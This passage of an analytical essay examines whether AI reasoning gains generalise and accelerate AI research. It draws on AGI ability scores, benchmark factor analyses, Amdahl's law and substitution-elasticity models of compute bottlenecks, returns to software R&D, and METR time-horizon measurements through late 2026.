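If other abilities tend to improve along with reasoning, models that became much better at reasoning should also have improved at the rest. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities from a classification that psychologists developed over more than a century of testing people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means a system matches a well-educated adult.

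| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The reasoning score rose from 0 to 7, while the score for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, stayed at 0. Two models are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if memory were a separate problem. The table is less informative about planning and personalisation because neither has its own score. Hendrycks and colleagues count planning as part of reasoning and personalisation as part of memory storage.

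They also describe long context windows as a "capability contortion", a strength that compensates for a weakness. In their view, this workaround uses a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The score of zero for memory storage therefore doesn't measure how much an agent can do with a long context window and good notes.

Even the choice of how to combine the scores depends on whether one ability can make up for another. For example, GPT-5's working memory scored 100% for text, 0% for sound, 25% for images and 50% for combining them. The ordinary average is 43.8%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also gives the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, which is only 1.9%. A zero would make the whole product zero, so the calculation needs a tiny number in its place. An ordinary average suits the reasoning-first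 view because a strength can offset a weakness, while a geometric mean suits the bottleneck view because one very low score brings down the whole result. Hendrycks and colleagues use a simple sum, but warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would still be severely impaired.

One of the paper's authors also co-wrote a companion essay, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which argued that ordinary engineering could probably close all the gaps except continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott expected continual learning to need a breakthrough about as large as the one behind o1, but not a change as fundamental as pretrained transformers. They also found that some apparent failures of reasoning were failures of vision. On a visual puzzle test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text.

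Adam Khoja gave even odds that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he said that newer models had made him more confident. *Continual Learning*, a reply to the framework, argues that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while progress on learning from experience is zero. The objection is fair, because two scores of zero give no trend to extend. Scores for newer models might have helped, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

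Benchmark scores, by contrast, tend to rise together. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, Epoch AI used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The typical correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

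Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reduced this problem by comparing models from the same period on four benchmarks. The main component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A second component seemed to separate tests that reward long searching from tests that reward broad knowledge. However, the last period contains only four models, and the best models had nearly full marks on some of the tests, where small differences mean little. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, two studies from 2023 had also disagreed, with one finding three separate factors and the other a single general one.

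Even a strong general factor would not show that better reasoning improves everything else. Epoch AI described a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate but companies pay to improve each because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in either world. Epoch AI saw slight evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were better at agentic tasks than their general level suggested, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. By late 2026 Claude was settling open mathematical problems. Its agentic skill may have carried over to mathematics, or Anthropic may have paid for that improvement separately, and we can't tell which from test scores.

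Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that no model has. It relies on differences between models, so a test on which they all score zero adds no information. A zero for memory storage is therefore compatible with a strong general factor across the abilities that the benchmarks do measure. The evidence somewhat supports the idea that those abilities help one another, but gives no reason to expect memory to improve with them.

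If the world is contingent, a strong reasoner probably won't gain the missing abilities automatically, but it might still help produce them. Companies improve separate abilities by building practice tasks and collecting data, which is largely engineering, and AI can do a growing share of it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", a system that can do all of AI R&D without people, and they allow that either could come first.

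### Whether each gain makes the next come sooner

The milestones in AI 2027 show how the last premise is supposed to work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one. That would take about nine months at 25 times the speed and less than one month at 250 times. They forecast about four months, because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 along the way. People alone would need about 4, 19 and then 95 years for successive steps, but the forecast gaps between milestones stay at four or five months because each gain raises the multiplier enough to offset the extra work in the next step.

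The main objection is that ideas get harder to find, so the extra effort may only keep progress at its old pace. Aschenbrenner agreed that ideas get harder to find, but thought it would be a strange coincidence if a millionfold increase in effort only just offset this, when much smaller increases had kept progress going in the past. His reply makes a large initial boost more plausible, but it is less convincing about whether the acceleration continues, because a company can replace a few hundred researchers with 100 million only once. Later gains have to come from better AI and more efficient use of chips.

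In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to, forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than in its earlier model, largely because it now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. This forecast came before the mathematical results of 2026. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years.

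In the new model, the fastest scenarios usually require each doubling of AI capabilities to take less time than the one before. That can happen without more computing power if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Further improvements in coding help less and less, because the computing power available for experiments limits how much code is worth running.

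## How the slowest part of research limits the speed-up

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI can do eight weeks' worth of the work ten times faster. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8, but the other two stay as they were, so the project now takes 2.8 weeks. AI has made most of the work ten times faster and the whole project only about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

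$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it is the bottleneck view in its simplest form. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so with *f* = 0.8 no value of *s* can give a speed-up of more than 5.

The same arithmetic helps to decide what to improve next. If AI does the same eight weeks of work 100 times faster instead of ten times faster, the overall speed-up rises from 3.6 to 4.8. If AI stays ten times faster but can also take on one of the two remaining weeks, the speed-up rises to 5.3. Once AI is fast at reasoning and coding, a modest ability to monitor training runs may therefore speed up research more than another large gain in reasoning.

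### How changing the work softens the limit

This calculation assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work as before, but researchers can replace some of the work that is still slow with work that has become fast. In the invented project about mathematics problems, someone had to watch the runs for days. If writing code takes almost no time, the team can write a program that compares each restarted run with its settings before the failure, so a person has to look only when something differs. The team can also build five versions of an idea and try them all on a small model, instead of spending a week arguing about which is best.

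Economists describe how far this can go with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the mix of work can't change at all. At σ = 1 people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of work, so they get proportionally more done of whichever kind has become faster. Above 1 they move their time towards the faster work, and below 1 they move it away, towards whatever is now holding them up. If people divide their time in the best way, the speed-up *U* is

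$$U=\left[f\,s^{\sigma-1}+(1-f)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

With σ = 0 this matches the first formula. As σ approaches 1 it becomes $s^f$, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas form. For *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 10 that gives a speed-up of 6.3, which is above the first formula's maximum of 5. There is a maximum whenever σ is below 1, but it can be much higher than 5. At σ = 0.5, for example, the maximum is 25, and the same values of *f* and *s* give a speed-up of 4.9.

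### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI models, worked out what this might imply for researcher uplift. An uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as making every researcher three times faster at everything. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the other half. With σ = 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

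Nobody knows the true σ for AI research, but it turns out to matter very little here. Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become, per hour, to produce eight times the code:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

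If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for total code output to rise eightfold. The time this frees for other work gives an uplift of about 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers move nearly all their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The effects of the change in coding time and the change in speed almost cancel. This is partly luck, because they cancel best when output rises about 7.4 times, which is close to 8.

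At σ = 0, each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. A researcher who used to spend half the day on that other work can at most double it, so their code output can at most double too, and an eightfold increase is impossible. Kwa thinks it implausible that an hour of coding now produces more than 23 times as much code as before, or that Anthropic's contributors now spend under 17% of their time coding. He concludes that σ is at least 0.5, which would mean that the strictest version of the bottleneck view is wrong about a researcher's working day.

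But all this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes matter more, and when Kwa allowed for that, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by a factor in the middle of that range, the uplift is about 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page to show the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics as a single sanity check.

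Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. Nate Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5 times, and Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. The uplift could also be higher, because if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic could help most by publishing how its researchers now divide their time, which would narrow down σ, and a better measure of code output than line counts.

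### Adding computing power

A researcher who works 2.5 times faster doesn't get 2.5 times as many chips. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a simple model of how the two combine in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

$$\text{progress}\propto\text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{compute}^{0.45}$$

Progress here means the pace at which algorithms improve, and compute means the computing power for experiments. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. With compute fixed, labour has to rise by a factor of $2^{1/0.55}$, or about 3.5, to double the pace. If labour rose by a factor of 2.5, as Kwa estimates, algorithms would improve about 1.7 times as fast.

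AI progress as a whole speeds up less than that, because part of it comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to larger runs and two thirds to algorithms. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3 times as much labour. On these numbers, Kwa's uplift of 2.5 makes AI progress about 1.4 times as fast. Greenblatt guessed a lower uplift of about 1.55 for Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic described in April 2026, but he had little confidence in that figure.

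The exponents are guesses too. Greenblatt finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, but also that they are the other way round. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would take 2.7 times as much labour in the first case and 10 times as much in the second. He also limits the model to changes of less than about thirtyfold, so it doesn't establish what effect millions of automated researchers would have.

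Labour in this model means everyone working faster, which is worth much more than having more people. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, four times as many researchers can't finish the sequence in a quarter of the time, though researchers who each worked four times faster would come closer. Much of AI's help comes from running extra copies, which is closer to adding people. A company that reports a "fourfold productivity gain" could mean that its researchers work four times faster, that it has the equivalent of four times as many researchers, or only that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The last is the weakest claim, because the company might never have attempted those tasks without AI.

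The difference between uplift and overall progress matters for safety policy because Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as a danger threshold. Anthropic wrote that reaching it would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it was seeing. Its staff survey had put uplift at about 4x, so the threshold would require about 40x. In Greenblatt's model, a true uplift of 40x would make overall progress more than five times faster. He concluded that Anthropic either has a very different model or was using "uplift" in a looser sense.

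Compute is also growing, by Kwa's estimate threefold a year. In Greenblatt's model, that growth makes algorithmic progress 1.6 times faster each year, even without help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, the pace would be about five times today's, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A company could then be moving very fast even if AI labour alone had not doubled its pace.

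### Whether compute sets a ceiling

In Greenblatt's model, enough labour can speed up progress without limit, although each doubling of the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour. But if labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other, adding labour eventually stops speeding up progress, however well a company chooses its experiments.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought worked through this possibility in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The standard formula for research output *Y* from compute *K* and labour *L*, giving the two equal weight, is

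$$Y=\left[\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

If *K* stays at 1 and ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and *Y* can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$. The formula gives these speed-ups:

| σ (ρ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (−1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
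| 0.83 (−0.2) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (0) | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is only 2. A person can move their own time towards a bottleneck, but a company can't turn spare researchers into chips. Measurements from today's companies settle so little because the last three rows of the table are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, though they differ enormously with unlimited labour.

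Epoch AI cited Oberfield and Raval's study of American factories, which estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, at about 0.7. It argued that a similar value in AI research would make an intelligence explosion fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient. Davidson thinks the factory figure is a poor guide because economists measured it where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automating research would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The factory data also show the effect of adding workers, rather than of making them more capable. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best. AI researchers can also try an idea on a small model first, which a washing-machine factory, for example, has no equivalent way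 of doing.

Greenblatt objected to this use of the formula for a different reason. He imagined a company with today's chips and a single worker, Bob, who is as capable as a typical AI company employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Bob could apply the same formula to the same factory figure and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make his company only a few times faster. That is absurd, because real companies, staffed by ordinary people, are already far more than a few times faster than his.

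Davidson replied that Bob would be misusing the formula. Bob can't keep his existing chips busy, so more chips would be worth nothing to him, and he shouldn't give labour and compute equal weight. Real companies spend heavily on both, which suggests that neither is yet a hard limit. I think this answers the objection about Bob, but Greenblatt's underlying point was stronger. Over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-millionfold, while the number of people working at the frontier grew perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, such a lopsided change should have left one of them nearly useless. Davidson found this fairly compelling, and it moved him further towards a σ close to 1.

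A sceptic can still say that research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because some ideas work in small models but fail in big ones. As companies bought more chips, they also trained bigger models, so the number of such experiments they could run has hardly grown and may have fallen. Davidson replies that if these experiments were the limit, software progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it did not.

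In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI companies directly from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of researchers and chips as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. If researchers and chips were hard to substitute for each other, the companies should have spent a growing share of their budgets on researchers, but they didn't. This gave a σ of about 2.6, high enough that compute would not be a bottleneck. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, which had become more expensive, the estimate fell to −0.1. σ can't be negative, but this estimate is within the margin of error of zero, which would mean that researchers and compute can't substitute for each other at all.

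They preferred the second version and became more worried about compute bottlenecks, though not hugely, because the data cover only four companies and involve a lot of guesswork. The data can't do much to settle the argument, since two reasonable ways of counting the same input give answers at opposite ends of the scale.

### When gains sustain themselves

For each gain to make the next one come sooner, better AI must add research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* expresses this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

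$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and *E* is research effort. The left-hand side is the rate at which *A* grows. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much adding effort at a given moment helps. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

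Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and it rises as *A* rises only if λ is larger than β. Economists call the ratio *r* = λ/β the returns to research effort, and the condition for accelerating growth is

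$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}>1$$

Roughly, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. To see what the threshold does, suppose that λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. If *r* = 2, the next three doublings take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 20 months, though in reality some physical limit would stop this. If *r* = 0.5, the next two doublings take 12 and 24 months. Automation could still have made research much faster than before, but the boost would fade.

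### The estimates from Forethought and Epoch AI

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program, so Epoch AI could compare the gains with the number of tests. It estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is just under the threshold of 1 but not clearly different from it. The middle estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software were above 1, but not significantly so, and each relied on a single average growth rate. Other economists had estimated *r* at about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole, so software looks unusually favourable to a feedback loop even if its *r* is below 1.

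Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more confident in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. If efficiency doubles more often than effort does, *r* is above 1. Earlier studies implied that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, and that the cost of running one halved about every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson settled on about six months for both. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, and that an intelligence explosion could follow even without more chips.

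Ho and Whitfill reworked the calculation for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their estimates of *r* for language models, based on counts of published papers, were also centred above 1. Because paper counts leave out computing power, they made a second estimate from OpenAI's record since late 2022, when its spending on compute was growing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They assumed software efficiency was growing threefold a year, and gave compute about two thirds of the weight in research, roughly its share of spending. This gave an *r* of about 0.96. In a software-only explosion, only labour grows, so only labour's one-third weight counts towards the feedback, which lowers *r* to about 0.3.

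Two numbers do most of the work here, the pace of software progress and the weight given to compute, and neither is well known. Anson Ho of Epoch AI now puts software progress at about tenfold a year, and Greenblatt gives compute a weight of 0.45. The same formula, with compute fixed, gives these values for the feedback parameter, which still has to exceed 1:

| Software efficiency grows | Compute's weight two thirds | Compute's weight 0.45 |
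|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold a year | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Only the combination most favourable to an explosion crosses the threshold, though well-informed people do believe the values it uses. Even the results in this table depend on labour always being able to make up for missing compute to some extent. If σ is below 1, the compute a company already has will eventually limit how fast research can go, and no value of *r* in the usual range will keep the feedback loop going.

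Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, went further and assumed that compute alone drives algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion. In their model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they forecast that AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than the past trend suggests. The model fitted results from two families of language models reasonably well, but other theories would have fitted them equally well.

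The equation has problems, as do the numbers. Jones designed the equation for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, and it puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that with infinitely many researchers it gives infinite progress in five minutes, when in reality the researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The equation also treats making AI better as equivalent to running more of it. If intelligence helps research much more than extra copies do, the true returns could be far higher, but a million copies of a weak model might contribute nothing.

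### Where software progress comes from

Even the basic quantity, how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same ability, is poorly measured. Published estimates, including their margins of error, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho estimates tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and says his estimate might change from day to day. He also doubts that it measures what people thought it did. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold a year would make it about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different.

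Much of the difference may come from better training data. Companies now filter their data heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use large models to produce text for training smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early example of this last method, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found that algorithms improved only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size were held fixed.

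Better data could still sustain an explosion if AI can produce it. Forethought has argued that it can, but that producing it will get harder. Companies have so far improved their data largely by getting more out of human experts and human-built software, and once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create the better examples itself. Models will also have to learn new techniques without the millions of tutorials and programs that were available for the old ones. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without changing whether it accelerates, because they make each step longer by about the same proportion. In the earlier example with *r* = 2, doublings that took 6, 4.2 and 3 months might take 9, 6.4 and 4.5, but would still get shorter. In Jones's equation this is a smaller θ with the same *r*. The argument fails if each new generation of data is harder to produce than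 the last by a growing margin.

Scale may be a bigger problem for Forethought's case. Some innovations save more computing power the larger the model, so a company that seems to be inventing better software may mostly be getting more out of an old idea by training bigger models. Researchers who compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, found that the transformer was 6 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. Extrapolating to the largest recent runs, they estimated an overall gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two innovations. Those runs are five orders of magnitude larger than the experiments, so the estimate could easily be wrong. But if even half of measured software progress depends on growing training runs, *r* halves when compute stops growing. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly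 block a software explosion, though it classes the problem as a compute bottleneck rather than a data one.

Even so, the two organisations' forecasts are close. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software would let a company get at least 100,000 times more out of the same hardware within a year, despite compute bottlenecks. Ho, who leans towards thinking those bottlenecks are strong, put the chance of progress on that scale at about 15%. Both expect automated research to go faster than human research, but they differ on how long the acceleration would last, and neither is sure.

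Ho and Whitfill think that more statistics on past progress will not help much, and propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers random compute budgets and counting the useful innovations each group finds. METR (2026) has made a small start on measuring returns to effort, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. At the contest's current stage, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Tracking how that cost rises as the easy improvements run out would directly measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, at least for small models.

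## Planning and acting over long tasks

In the earlier examples, coding became much faster, but monitoring a training run still took days. By late 2026, AI agents could finish some tasks that take a skilled person several working days. We need to look at what goes wrong as tasks get longer to judge how much of this ability came from better reasoning and how far it extends to real projects.

### A project in which every step is sound

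Suppose an agent has ten days on a set of chips to find out whether a new training method beats the old one. A fair comparison needs three full runs, one of the old method and two of the new, and each takes two days. That leaves four days for preparation.

The agent starts by tuning the new method's settings on small models. It sets up each run properly and reads the results correctly. The method keeps getting slightly better, so each result is a good reason to try one more run. After seven days the agent has excellent settings, but the remaining three days are only enough for one full run, so it can't tell which method is better.

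A checker would find no mistake in any step of the agent's work. The agent failed because it never worked out that the tuning had to stop on the fourth day. The arithmetic is simple, so someone who holds the reasoning-first view can say that a better reasoner would have done it. But nobody gave the agent this problem to solve, and no result from a small run would have prompted it. The agent had to ask for itself how much time was left and what the rest of the project needed, and keep asking, because a plan made on the first day may be wrong by the fifth. If a full run crashes, for example, the agent might have to give up the repeat to finish the comparison.

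Researchers used to doubt that language models could plan and carry out long tasks. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that such models can't plan by themselves, and in 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models that solved short puzzles failed on longer versions. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, but one reply to these claims is still useful because it separates making a plan from carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the models in the puzzle experiments had followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed, so their mistakes evidently came in carrying out the plan.

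### How small errors add up

If a task has *n* steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the chance that it gets them all right is $p^n$. The number of steps at which this chance falls to *s* is

$$n=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is right 99% of the time reaches even odds (*s* = 0.5) at about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time does so at about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
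|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha and colleagues concluded from this calculation that a small gain in accuracy per step can let an agent do much longer tasks, though people often use it to argue that agents will never manage long tasks, since even a small error rate eventually ruins them. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, so progress on that test seems to have nearly stopped, yet it lets the agent do tasks ten times as long. In general, halving the error rate doubles the length of task. Some of what looks like a new ability to handle long projects could therefore come from slightly more reliable reasoning at each step, as the reasoning-first view would predict.

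The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave a lasting error, so its odds of success fall to even after 693 steps instead of 69. Making a tenth as many errors would have helped it by the same amount. The gain from catching errors depends on how easily they can be undone. An agent can rewrite a faulty line of code in seconds, but it can't restore a dataset after deleting the only copy.

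The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that the steps lead to the goal. The agent that tuned its settings for seven days could have completed every step perfectly, making $p^n$ equal to 1, and still failed. The formula doesn't account for whether an agent drops a bad plan.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

To measure execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge that a task required. The knowledge was a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan was the word that the experimenters named at each turn, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

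In the first experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, with 32 billion weights, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The models became less accurate as they went along, whereas people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

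The models' accuracy may have fallen over many turns because the context grew longer, or because they were imitating their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, very large models were still nearly perfect, so length alone hardly affected them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. It is a plausible result of pretraining, since a text full of wrong sums most naturally continues with another one.

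Reasoning fixed this, but making the models larger did not. Models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than a few numbers when answering directly, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. With at least 80% success, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If accuracy was constant across steps, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900.

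This is fairly direct evidence for the reasoning-first view. A fault that seemed to belong to long tasks disappeared when models learned to reason, without a separate remedy. However, the task is very unlike research. An agent with access to a computer would add up the numbers with a three-line program and make no errors. Each turn also has one correct action, while an agent running an experiment has hundreds of reasonable ones. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

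### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR measures agents on complete tasks instead of single steps. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the average time of those who succeeded. METR then has an agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results:

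$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon means that the agent can do tasks that take a human two hours. People often misread it as the time the agent can work alone, but an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the human. METR also doesn't count a task as longer just because it contains more of the same work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already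 been tried.

Results on individual tasks also help to explain why agents fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had even odds, only about 3% of the tasks would turn out the same way six times in a row, compared with the two thirds that did. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length must therefore have come from something particular in the task that it couldn't do, rather than from random slips. Longer tasks are more likely to contain such an obstacle, so success still falls with length. The agent would have to learn whatever it was missing, because being more careful wouldn't help much.

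### Horizons by late 2026

When METR introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example used in AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein.

METR then began to run out of long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, but only to 31. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member predicted early in 2026 that the evaluators would struggle to make tasks that would stay hard enough through the year. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

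METR used new, harder tasks for its November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimisation tasks, and were improving on work that is hard to score.

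If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year. In the simple model of compounding errors, this is equivalent to raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% in one year and to 99.99% in the next. The invented project about mathematics problems needed two people for three weeks, or about 240 hours of work. If the trend continued, in a little under a year models would have an even chance of completing tasks of that length, provided the tasks were as clearly specified as METR's.

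The post from early 2026 included a guess that horizons on tasks like those in METR's older set would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The 27-hour figure comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't show that the guess was wrong.

### How firm the numbers are

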